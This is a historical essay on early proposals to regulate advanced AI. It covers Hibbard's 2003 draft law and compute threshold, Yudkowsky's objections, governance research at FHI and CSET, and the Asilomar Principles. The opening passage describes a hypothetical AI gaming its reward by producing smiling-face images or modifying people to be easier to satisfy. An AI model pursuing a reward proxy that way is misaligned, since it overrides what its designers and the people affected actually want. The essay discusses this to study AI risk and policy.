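The two men were still arguing in 2006, when Yudkowsky used the 2001 column as an example of failure in a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk. He asked whether Hibbard's AI would end up covering the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that such pictures would not fool a superintelligence. In a message that Hibbard reproduces, Yudkowsky replied that the outcome looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. He argued that the AI could not inspect its own code and reject it as mistaken, because the AI is the code. Early in its development, the AI could not have made the pictures, so he thought its training would never have taught it that they did not count as smiles.

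Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. An accurate model of the world helps a machine predict what will trigger its reward but doesn't change what the reward is. Six years later, Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that an AI of his design would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiling faces, but drugging people into contentment is surely one way of modifying them. By then he had replaced his design with a new technical proposal. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an undated list of his writings, that the paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute and that he became a research associate there in December 2012.

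Hibbard's mistake about rewards does not rule out licensing, embedded inspectors or controls on chips, because a government could adopt any of these with a different safety standard. In the passages that Hibbard quoted or kept, Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule and the competence of Congress, but did not discuss how regulation would be enforced.

### The threshold against later hardware

When Hibbard wrote, 10^15 operations per second was far beyond any existing computer. He used a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, to illustrate the kind of facility where he expected machine intelligence to appear. It could perform 4 × 10^13 operations per second, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. The table compares the threshold and the limit for a single chip with the approximate peak speeds of some well-known machines.

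| Machine | Operations per second | Share of the 10^15 threshold | Against the chip limit of 10^11 to 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 games console (2000) | 6 × 10^9 | 1/160,000 | below |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 4 × 10^13 | 1/25 | each processor below |
| Radeon HD 4850 home graphics card (2008) | 10^12 | 1/1,000 | 1 to 10 times the limit |
| iPhone 15 Pro, neural-network processor (2023) | 3.5 × 10^13 | 1/29 | 35 to 350 times the limit |
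| Nvidia H100 AI chip (2022) | 10^15 | 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 times the limit |

Home graphics cards reached the higher chip limit within about five years of the draft. The ban on open sales would now cover recent iPhones, and about thirty of them together reach the speed that Hibbard reserved for a national project. A single H100 also reaches that speed, and newer AI chips are faster. Hibbard had assumed that chips would stop getting faster at around 10^12 operations per second, which he thought would be plenty for sound and graphics.

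The draft does not define an operation, and the definition affects which hardware would be legal. The Earth Simulator's figure is for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, whereas those for the phone and the H100 are for the shorter numbers that neural networks use. In 64-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs fewer than 10^14 operations per second, so by that measure it would be legal without an exemption.

Hibbard's guess about the brain has held up better than his guess about chips. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith also concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software. But Hibbard did not foresee that chips this fast would become ordinary commercial products without producing anything like a human mind. His rule would certainly have required inspections of the companies that now train large AI models on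 tens of thousands of chips, but it would also have required them for anyone with one such chip in an office.

A fixed threshold can also become too high, as better algorithms allow smaller machines to do dangerous things. Hibbard listed this among the "wild cards" that might upset his plan. One was that an AI project called Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Another was that Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2s, which together would have run at about six times the threshold, although each was too slow to need a certificate. Hibbard concluded that strategy must be adaptable, but he gave nobody the power to revise the threshold.

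Later lawmakers have measured total computation instead of speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A machine running at exactly Hibbard's threshold would need about 317 years to perform that many. Total computation is the more sensible measure because a developer can do the same training on a slower machine by running it for longer. The figure can still go out of date, so it matters that the European Commission can change it.

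### One person's ask

A request counts as an ask only if it names a public body and an act that others can check. The speed threshold in Hibbard's draft, with its licences and inspectors, meets this test because anyone could tell whether Congress had enacted it. He did not name Congress, but he gave the oversight to the American National Academies and wrote elsewhere of a federal project, so he can only have meant Congress. His proposal for treaties does not meet the test, because he named no states and gave the new bodies no definite powers.

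The draft is weaker on timing. Hibbard had just written that regulation at that stage would do harm, so he was drafting a law for some unspecified later time. Without a date, it would be hard ever to say that Congress had refused, though one could eventually say that it had complied. Even so, the domestic part of the draft is a demand, and a fairly detailed one for its time. Yudkowsky said he had never before heard anyone call for a specific regulation.

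The demand still came from one man. Three years later, in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) reviewed the speakers for a conference on superhuman AI and found none likely to argue for regulating it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, believed that a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's measures. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of no work in which he called for regulating AI.

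One person did agree with Hibbard. James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replied the same day to him and the mailing lists, saying that regulation had received too little attention. But Hughes wanted moderate rules, partly to head off demands for a complete ban. He proposed no threshold, licence or agency in his short message, so he and Hibbard both wanted regulation but did not yet share a specific request.

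Hibbard also lacked allies because he disagreed with SIAI about how AI would cause harm. In Haas's account, experts derive their policies from the causal beliefs they share. Hibbard expected rich institutions to build machines that served their owners, and a law controlling what institutions build is a sensible response to that. Yudkowsky expected somebody to lose control of a machine that improved itself very quickly, and he thought such a law would not address that danger, so Hibbard could not have won him over by drafting it better. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email to the organisers of the 2006 conference, Hibbard (2006) asked how SIAI's design would ever be enforced without government, unless SIAI meant to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react.

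In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) had argued that this plan would not work, because SIAI was unlikely to beat Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and if it did, the government would take over the project. He also doubted that SIAI could stop other developers by political means, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from ever more intelligent systems. Hibbard was the community's most persistent advocate of politics, and this doubt applies to his own movement too, though less strongly, since he wanted voters to accept safer AI rather than go without AI.

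Under the weak reading of "policy enterprise", the answer about Hibbard himself is different, because he took part in MIRI's common practice of research on safe design when he joined as a research associate. He and MIRI could work together on that research without agreeing about Congress.

### Other proposals before 2014

The few other writers who wanted something from governments mostly wanted different things. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for limits on the pursuit of knowledge he considered too dangerous in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He suggested strict codes of ethics for scientists and a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register (2000) judged the proposed regime not very practical. Joy addressed his demand to humanity in general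 rather than to a particular government.

The law professor John McGinnis wanted governments to fund friendly AI but not to regulate AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that government support would make friendly AI more likely to arrive before dangerous kinds. He considered both a ban and regulation infeasible, because AI is central to military power and restraint would strengthen "the worst nations on earth". His proposal resembles the selective support that Yudkowsky had recommended in 2001, with the government added as a donor. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, McGinnis also thought that AI research was much harder to detect than nuclear weapons because people could do it in a garage. Hibbard had expected the opposite, and so far he has been right about the most capable systems, which companies train in large, conspicuous data centres.

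In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to LessWrong's summary, they modelled these on the boards that review medical and social research at universities. A university can set up such a board without a new law, but US federal rules require one for much research on human subjects, so a legislator could have turned the idea into a bill.

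Grant Wilson, a lawyer, argued in 2013 for an international treaty on the catastrophic risks of emerging technologies, including AI. Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy covered regulation, along with other social measures and many technical designs, in a long survey of responses to AGI risk, which MIRI first published as a technical report that year. Their survey made the proposals easier to find, but they were collecting proposals rather than asking a government to adopt one. Several writers who favoured regulation had also been vague about the details, according to LessWrong.

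In 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that governments would act before an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement so striking that the public and politicians could no longer ignore the possibility of AGI. They feared that full human-level AI might follow soon after, while negotiating a new arms control treaty would take much longer.

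## Governance research: studying policy before recommending it

From 2012 a few people who feared advanced AI studied what governments might do about it, without yet asking them to act. They called this work "AI strategy" at first and "AI governance" later. By 2019 it had grown from a series of forum posts into research centres at Oxford and in Washington. For most of those years the leading researchers thought it was too early to recommend policies.

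### Between technical safety and advocacy

Governance research studies the people and institutions around AI systems, while technical safety research studies the systems themselves. When FLI invited grant proposals in 2015, its computer science topics included how to prove that a system meets its formal requirements, how to make sure that such a system doesn't misbehave anyway, and how people can keep control of it once it is running. Governance researchers ask who is likely to build advanced AI, whether rival builders will neglect safety to get there first, and what an inspector could check.

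The border with advocacy is harder to draw. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, tried to draw it in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He defined strategy research as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, and "policy implementation" as everything people do to bring a policy about, including lobbying, party politics and work inside government. His colleague Jade Leung pointed out a gap between the two, because somebody has to work out which laws or agencies would carry out a strategy before anyone can lobby for them.

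The political scientist Allan Dafoe divided the field more finely in a draft that Flynn quotes, comparing it to planning a new city. Some researchers study the technical landscape, such as the price and strength of steel. Others study politics, meaning what developers, residents and businesses want and how their aims might conflict. Work on governance produces an ideal masterplan, and work on policy produces the measures for building the city. Only the policy work has to end in a recommendation to government.

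### Muehlhauser's questions

In early 2012 Muehlhauser started a series of posts on LessWrong about what people worried about AI should do. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) introduces the series and argues for planning ahead because nobody can run several intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and keep the best one. He listed dozens of open questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how people working on AI safety should deal with governments and corporations. Some odder questions came from a workshop, such as whether researchers could build Friendly AI on a settlement at sea.

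The comments on the post show that the community disagreed widely about how likely an AI disaster was. A commenter close to FHI recalled that people there gave probabilities of 20 to 80 percent to each step of the argument: that AI would arrive this century, that it would then improve itself explosively, and that this would end in disaster. Multiplied together, these came to roughly 10 to 20 percent. The commenter thought SIAI considered disaster much more likely. Groups that disagree this much can still want the same research, but they might well disagree about how much freedom or economic growth a government should give up to reduce the danger.

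A year later, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013) set out a case for optimism about how governments would handle AI, crediting its structure to Carl Shulman. The argument is that AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous, because performance in fields like speech and vision mostly improves smoothly. Leaders who see the signals will take precautions, as they did against asteroids, because an AI disaster would also hit them and their countries. The precautions will work because leaders can find good experts by simple means and can use early AI systems to help make later ones safe.

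Muehlhauser put the chance of no visible signals above 10 percent, thought leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to be inadequate. By June 2013, in *Elites and AI*, he answered the question in his title with "probably not". To improve on this answer, he wanted to study how leaders had handled earlier dangers, including nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and CFCs. In his spare time he listened to audiobooks, including histories of the atomic bomb and the CIA, and posted passages that showed how policymakers behave. He said he was collecting material and not yet analysing it, which shows how small the field was.

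His pessimism could have supported either a campaign, since leaders who are likely to fail on their own may need help, or Yudkowsky's view that people who understood the danger should solve the problem themselves. Muehlhauser asked for help with the research.

Some people also feared what governments would do if they listened. The LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* covers much of what a campaigner might ask for, including stronger treaties, better verification and a more effective United Nations. But its author presented the subject as one for research and perhaps donations. Yudkowsky had feared that officials would understand too little about AI, whereas this author feared that they would understand its military value well, and that talk of an arms race could lead governments to start one earlier. The author consulted two people before posting even on LessWrong.

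### Puerto Rico and the first grants

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the subject academic standing in 2014. He argued that a hard takeoff was possible and could produce an extremely powerful agent with goals that conflict with human survival. Late in the book he proposed a "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, but he didn't name anyone to enforce it. In the last chapter he gave priority to strategic analysis and to building a capable group of people and institutions, and he did not end with a demand on any government.

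From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought leading AI developers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. The aim was to identify promising research directions, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). FLI kept the press out, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Those rules suit a frank discussion among scientists but not the launch of a political campaign.

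FLI then published an open letter on research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft and that more than five thousand people signed the letter. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not name any government. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report for Open Philanthropy, expresses uncertainty about how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many topics in the attached document.

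Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research after the conference. FLI planned to award about $6 million of it in a first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July 2015, Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 applications, would share about $7 million over three years.

The largest grant, $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy research led by Bostrom. That was about a fifth of the $7 million. Other grants funded a study of how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial and another on keeping weapons under human control, so policy's full share was somewhat higher.

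FLI had asked applicants for the policy centres to first map the possible policies, from voluntary industry guidelines to compulsory global rules, and from monitoring hardware to monitoring individual people. Applicants would then choose criteria for comparing the policies, such as whether anyone could verify compliance, whether a rule would hold back useful technology, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed. Several weaknesses of Hibbard's 2003 draft fall under these criteria. The last step, which would take most of the work, was to forecast how AI would develop under each policy and say which policies were best.

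FLI was not opposed to recommending policy, since a centre that finished this programme would have had recommendations to make, but it expected the analysis to come first. It did not wait for that analysis on autonomous weapons. Its call for proposals listed a ban on some of them as a question for legal research, but the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced both the grants and an open letter in favour of a ban.

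### Open Philanthropy and early regulation

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (August 2015) describes a risk that any work in the field would draw attention to AI and so make "counterproductive regulation" more likely. Open Philanthropy, the second funder, expected the grant and similar work to reduce this risk on balance, presumably because officials who did decide to regulate would have better research to draw on.

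Open Philanthropy's grant page treats bad regulation as a danger and does not discuss the danger of having no regulation. Open Philanthropy did not go as far as Yudkowsky, who in 2001 came close to saying that all regulation would be harmful. The summary of possible interventions in GiveWell's report mentions education, technical research, and research in law, ethics, economics and policy, but not campaigning for a law. This was ordinary caution for a funder new to the subject. It also meant that people could now apply for a grant to study AI policy but had no comparable source of money for lobbying.

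GiveWell's report also discussed the use of advanced AI by states, which MIRI and FHI had largely left alone. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that a country expecting a rival to make great advances in AI might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and among the hardest to do anything about.

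### Directions without destinations

FHI produced the fullest early attempt to derive principles for government from the prospect of superintelligence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what people should look for in a policy if superintelligence were likely to arrive this century. They assumed its arrival without arguing for it. They revised the paper until 2018, and it appeared in a book in 2020.

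People disagree about what governments are for, and the three did not want to take sides, so they used what they called a "vector field" approach. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how a person who holds it should move once superintelligence is in prospect. Someone who gives economic equality a weight of X today should give it a weight of f_Y(X) under Y, the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. If f_Y adds a fixed amount, everyone should care more about equality than before, whatever their starting position. If f_Y were different for every ideology, the method would produce only a long list of separate answers.

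They argued that superintelligence might make the world so rich that a tiny fraction of its wealth could satisfy a wide range of needs and values. They calculated that giving every person $40,000 a year out of 5 percent of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2018, or about six doublings. In such a world, it matters more that the powerful are at least slightly generous than how generous they are on average.

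They presented their conclusions as desirable qualities of a policy, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Some are uncontroversial, such as developing safety techniques that don't cost too much, but others are drastic. One is that the world should have a feasible way to stabilise itself if it could not otherwise avoid a catastrophic failure to cooperate, which might mean intensive global surveillance or a single authority able to impose order.

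They recommended almost nothing to governments and left concrete proposals to "further research". In a footnote, they said that policymakers should put more effort into solving existing problems of global coordination, as practice for larger ones. They did not say which public body should do this, and the advice was so general that almost any diplomat could claim to be following it already.

Their method also made it hard to agree on a common set of proposals. If one government gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and another gives it 8, and both add 1 because of superintelligence, they end up at 3 and 9, as far apart as before. Governments with different starting points can all move in the direction the paper recommends, but to write a law they have to agree on one position. Bostrom and his colleagues recognised this when they wrote that proposals would have to suit the resources and political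 constraints of particular actors.

### From Oxford to Washington

Dafoe brought political science into a field that philosophers and programmers had started. He was an assistant professor at Yale and had studied the causes of peace and the role of reputation and honour in war. When he gave a talk on AI and international politics to an effective altruist audience, he was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at FHI. The group grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI. Flynn was the centre's founding assistant director, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

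In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which collected questions from many disciplines that researchers would have to answer so that humanity could manage advanced AI well. It sorted them into three clusters: the technical landscape, politics and ideal governance. Policy had been a fourth cluster in the draft that Flynn quoted a year earlier, but was not a separate cluster in the published version. The agenda was meant to recruit and guide researchers, and it made no specific request of a state. By then FHI's researchers had addressed governments elsewhere, most visibly in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

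The larger change came in January 2019, when Georgetown University launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years, nearly eight times what FLI's 37 teams had received in total. CSET studied AI and related technologies for officials in Washington who were deciding on matters like chips, trade and immigration. Advisers to such officials can't easily postpone every recommendation until researchers agree on a strategy for superintelligence.

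### Flynn's case for waiting

In September 2017, Flynn told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that most of them could not yet contribute directly to AI policy. He reported "a wide consensus in the community" against proposing concrete policies too soon. Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy were among those who had commented on his drafts, though he stressed that none of them had endorsed the post. The consensus was probably real, but it came from a small circle whose members funded, employed and sometimes lived with one another, so it did not reflect many independent opinions. In 2015, for example, GiveWell had disclosed that two of its research analysts shared a house with MIRI's director.

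Flynn made an exception for a few requests that he thought would be sound whatever happened. He thought governments should fund safety research, commit to a common good principle and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that they might pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. One reviewer thought even this list might be controversial. Another, Miles Brundage, warned that big new projects could leak information and make AI more political, and suggested that governments might instead subsidise developers who opened themselves to inspection. None of these suggestions specified a government or an amount of money, so none was an ask in the strict sense. But they show that by 2017 some people at the centre of the field had a short list of things they wanted from states.

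**Nobody knew which policies would help.** Flynn thought it was unclear whether there should be a national AI laboratory, tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, or strict liability for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people argue, at least tentatively, that openness and regulation might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be good. Researchers also disagreed about whether power should be centralised, so lobbying for either approach in 2017 would have been risky. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thought the world might need a central power to prevent catastrophe. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, wanted to avoid centralised solutions and thought that top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse. They preferred a network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to people only when it met criteria agreed in advance.

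But if nobody can tell whether a national laboratory would make the world safer, going without one could also be a mistake. To justify waiting, Flynn needed a reason to think that acting wrongly is worse than failing to act.

**His reason was that early mistakes are hard to undo.** People who have just won a law can't easily lobby for its opposite, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. The longest reply on policy under the post, by a reader who wrote as klevanoff, accepted this point but drew a different conclusion. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, Vladimir Putin had just spoken about AI's strategic importance, and Washington think tanks were hiring. Early decisions by people who care less about safety would also be hard to undo. The reply also argued that those who speak first gain influence and help decide whether officials see AI as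 a matter of safety or of military advantage. On this reasoning, the harder it is to change course later, the more advocates lose by staying silent.

The history of CFCs also fits poorly with Flynn's argument. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2014) had suggested that the study of AI risk might be where CFC research was by 1980, or where climate research was by 1975. By 1980 the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans, although scientists were still arguing about how much ozone the gases would destroy. This partial ban did not prevent the much broader treaty of 1987.

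Flynn could answer that anyone who accepted the ozone hypothesis knew that fewer CFCs meant less damage, but nobody could be sure which direction of AI policy was safer. That answer seems fair for a national laboratory or a change in patent law, but less convincing for a modest measure such as requiring developers to report accidents, which would give later governments more information and could be repealed.

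Flynn thought the field first needed "disentanglement research", which turns vague, interlocking questions into ones that ordinary specialists can answer. Their answers would lead to policy recommendations, which many more people could then work on. His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of a good classification of the ways AI might develop, which would let researchers say that a given policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

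Flynn admitted that he had tried such research and failed, and did not know how people like Bostrom did it. His best advice was to find a topic and "do magic". One reader searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word "disentanglement", found nothing and asked for three examples. Another reader, with experience of medicine, doubted that clever outsiders could understand large institutions by theorising about them. This reader thought that if ten effective altruists theorised about the medical establishment, an insider could refute their ideas in minutes. If the same is true of governments, researchers would learn more by first working with them on less important matters.

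**Policy work might have to begin before people are ready.** A commenter summed up the post as *AI policy is important, but we don't really know where to begin* and asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear. The commenter suggested that anticipating everything that could go wrong might be as hopeless for a policy as for an AI design, but that people are more likely to get a second chance with a policy. It might therefore be better to start, observe the results and correct mistakes.

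This objection denies that the field could finish its research before acting, which makes it more fundamental than a complaint about delay. The 2003 quarrel gives it some support. Hibbard's draft drew a precise objection from Yudkowsky within a day, which vaguer calls for regulation had not done, and no legislature had to pass the rule first. So Flynn's worry about lasting mistakes justifies caution about lobbying but hardly justifies withholding drafts.

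A few years of trial and error can show whether developers comply with a law and what it costs them, but not whether the law would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers still have to rely on theory for that question.

The bottleneck remained in November 2021, when *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide, described the field as being at a very early stage, with its key questions not yet formalised. It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Flynn, whose forum post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", had already made a specific proposal by then. After moving to CSET, he and his colleague Saif Khan published a paper with the Brookings Institution in 2020 that urged the United States and other democracies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment to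 China.

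## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In September 2017 Flynn reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete AI policies too soon. Eight months earlier, many people in the same circle had agreed on 23 general principles at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. FLI had gathered AI researchers, company founders, economists, lawyers and philosophers there for a sequel to its Puerto Rico meeting. The principles go further than FLI's 2015 open letter, which only recommended research. They cover privacy, weapons, the sharing of wealth and the control of superintelligence.

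The AI risk community played a large part in the event. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom spoke about how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact. All three founders of the Cambridge centre CSER gave talks or sat on panels, and CSER (2017) reported that its researchers and advisers had helped develop the principles. MIRI staff signed them. But the guests also included prominent researchers who publicly doubted that superintelligence was worth worrying about.

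### From a long list to 23 principles

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) developed the principles. The organisers reviewed existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology, and wrote a draft based on the points where these views overlapped. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees at length and revised the draft substantially in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and proposed changes. They added several new principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees about every version and kept a principle only if at least 90 percent of them supported it.

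Little on the list was original, and some people saw that as its strength. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, knew of earlier sets of principles from Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said he signed because FLI had produced "something like a meta-analysis" of the existing proposals instead of another rival set.

In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and described a lunch session at which the guests debated the wording. Some rolled their eyes at the whole project, while others became emotionally invested in it. His own group, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached answers he thought were obviously correct. His girlfriend told him that people at other tables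 did everything short of coming to blows.

Somewhat more than 100 people took part in the conference. Two critiques give much higher figures. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) gives almost 1,000, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives over 1,000. These figures are closer to the number of AI researchers who signed the principles in the first weeks after the conference, and may come from it.

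### Who would have to act

FLI grouped the principles by subject. The five under "research issues" cover the purpose of AI research, who should fund work on using AI safely, and how researchers should treat one another. The thirteen under "ethics and values" range from safety and privacy to human control and autonomous weapons. The five under "longer-term issues" deal with AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017, and include the only references to existential risk and superintelligence.

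Sorting the same principles by who would have to act gives a different result. The wording often leaves unclear who that is, so some placements in the table are debatable.

| Who would have to act | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and developers | Research Goal, Research Culture, Race Avoidance, Safety, Failure Transparency, Responsibility, Value Alignment, Human Values, Common Good | 9 |
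| Investors and funders | Research Funding | 1 |
| Whoever uses or controls AI systems | Liberty and Privacy, Human Control, Non-subversion | 3 |
| Public authorities | Science-Policy Link, Judicial Transparency, Personal Privacy, AI Arms Race | 4 |
| Nobody in particular | Shared Benefit, Shared Prosperity, Capability Caution, Importance, Risks, Recursive Self-Improvement | 6 |

Only two of the 23 principles explicitly refer to states or their officials. Science-Policy Link mentions policy-makers, and Common Good rules out developing superintelligence for the benefit of a single state or organisation. Three more imply a state. Judicial Transparency is about courts, Personal Privacy includes a right to one's own data that would need a law behind it, and AI Arms Race is about weapons, which are bought mainly by governments. A generous reader could add Research Funding, Liberty and Privacy,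 Shared Prosperity, Risks and Recursive Self-Improvement, since governments fund research, hold personal data, levy taxes and regulate dangerous things. But no principle names a particular government, agency or treaty body, so none is a policy demand.

### Four principles that come close to government

**Science-Policy Link.** The full text is "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers." Researchers can follow this principle whether they want Congress to pass a licensing law or not to regulate the industry at all. It still marks a change from 2001, when Yudkowsky distrusted official involvement. Blue and Hogan object that conflict also has a place in making policy, and doubt that officials should be expected to align with an industry.

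The Race Avoidance principle calls for rival developers to work together so that none of them skimps on safety. The argument for it, in Alexander's notes, is that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. He thought this suggested a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. The principle does not call for regulation, and relies on cooperation between rivals who have a reason to cheat. Lin asked how anyone would get them to cooperate. He thought a shared professional culture would have to come first, and that AI was badly placed to develop one because, unlike law or medicine, it had no required training or licence. The conference could also do little about races between countries, because most of the guests were American or European. Alexander ended up asking his blog's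 readers for contacts among Chinese and Russian AI scientists.

The AI Arms Race principle reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It bears more directly on what governments do than any other principle, but its wording leaves open who should avoid the race and how. States could sign a treaty or informally show restraint. A general might even argue for getting so far ahead that nobody tries to catch up. The consensus text was weaker than the ban that FLI's own open letter had favoured in 2015, but it brought together people with different reasons for supporting it. Toby Walsh, a signatory quoted by FLI, feared that armies would field "stupid AI" unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon, another, did not want his own research to help anyone start a war.

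The Recursive Self-Improvement principle says that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The wording is stronger than usual, since only three of the 23 principles contain "must". This principle is also the closest to Yudkowsky's old fear of a hard takeoff. But it doesn't specify who would impose the measures, how strict they would have to be or who would check compliance. A company could decide that its own tests were strict enough, or argue that a general-purpose system which happens to be good at AI research was not "designed" to improve itself. Hibbard's draft regulation of 2003, despite its many faults, included a threshold, licences and inspectors.

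### The effect of the 90 percent rule

A threshold of 90 percent gives a small minority a veto. If 120 people took part, a text needed 108 supporters, so 13 people could remove it by withholding support. Under simple majority rule, removing it would have taken 60. Someone who wanted a principle on licensing AI developers, for example, would have had to satisfy company researchers wary of regulation, academics who thought superintelligence a distraction, and AI risk researchers who shared Flynn's view that concrete proposals were premature. Any of these groups might have had 13 members present. The AI risk community may therefore have been an obstacle itself, and a lower threshold would not necessarily have produced demands on governments.

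Putting several versions of a principle to the same test also favours the mildest. Suppose that 75 percent of participants would have supported "governments should ban lethal autonomous weapons" and 95 percent would have supported a sentence about avoiding an arms race. Only the sentence about an arms race would have survived. FLI's account does not include the versions that failed, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The earlier stages also favoured milder principles, because the organisers had built their first draft from points of overlap.

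Vague wording helps a text reach such a threshold, because people can support it for incompatible reasons. Under the Risks principle, efforts to reduce the risks of AI must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin considered a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth but had a probability of only 0.000001 percent. With 7.5 billion people alive, the expected toll is 75 deaths, which would justify a modest safety programme. Including ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future raises it to 100 million, which would justify almost any expense. Lin worried that such enormous numbers could mislead anyone who relied on expected values. People who ignore future generations can sign the principle alongside people who care about little else, while disagreeing completely about how much to spend.

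The rule also applied to each principle separately, so 90 percent of participants did not necessarily support the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90 percent support and the objections were spread at random, only about 9 percent of participants would have supported all 23 (0.9^23 ≈ 0.09). The real figure was surely much higher, because some principles must have had almost everyone's support and the same people probably objected more than once, but it may still have been well below 90 percent.

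Another group used a different procedure after a conference at Asilomar in April 2026. The conference secretariat itself adopted *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), drawing on deliberations among more than 100 experts. This procedure allows organisers to keep a sentence even if several participants dislike it, but they cannot claim, as FLI could, that nearly everyone present supported it.

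### Signing without agreeing about the risk

The AI risk community most needed agreement on the Capability Caution principle, since the community's warnings assume that AI could far surpass people. The principle begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about "upper limits on future AI capabilities". A person can accept this without believing that superintelligence is likely or even worth much thought.

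Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told FLI that this one bothered him. He agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions. But he thought it implied that AI would soon become superhumanly intelligent and that people should worry about it, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems. He was "much more worried about job loss" than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and more worried about a terrorist programming an AI to kill Americans than about an AI deciding to do so itself.

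Roman Yampolskiy, who had proposed review boards for AGI research in 2012, read the same sentence as support for his own view. He said that AI researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers design for the worst case, and that no harm is done if they turn out to be wrong. Weld would surely reply that the preparations do harm if they take money and attention away from unemployment. Both men had signed the principles, but they would have given a government nearly opposite advice about its priorities.

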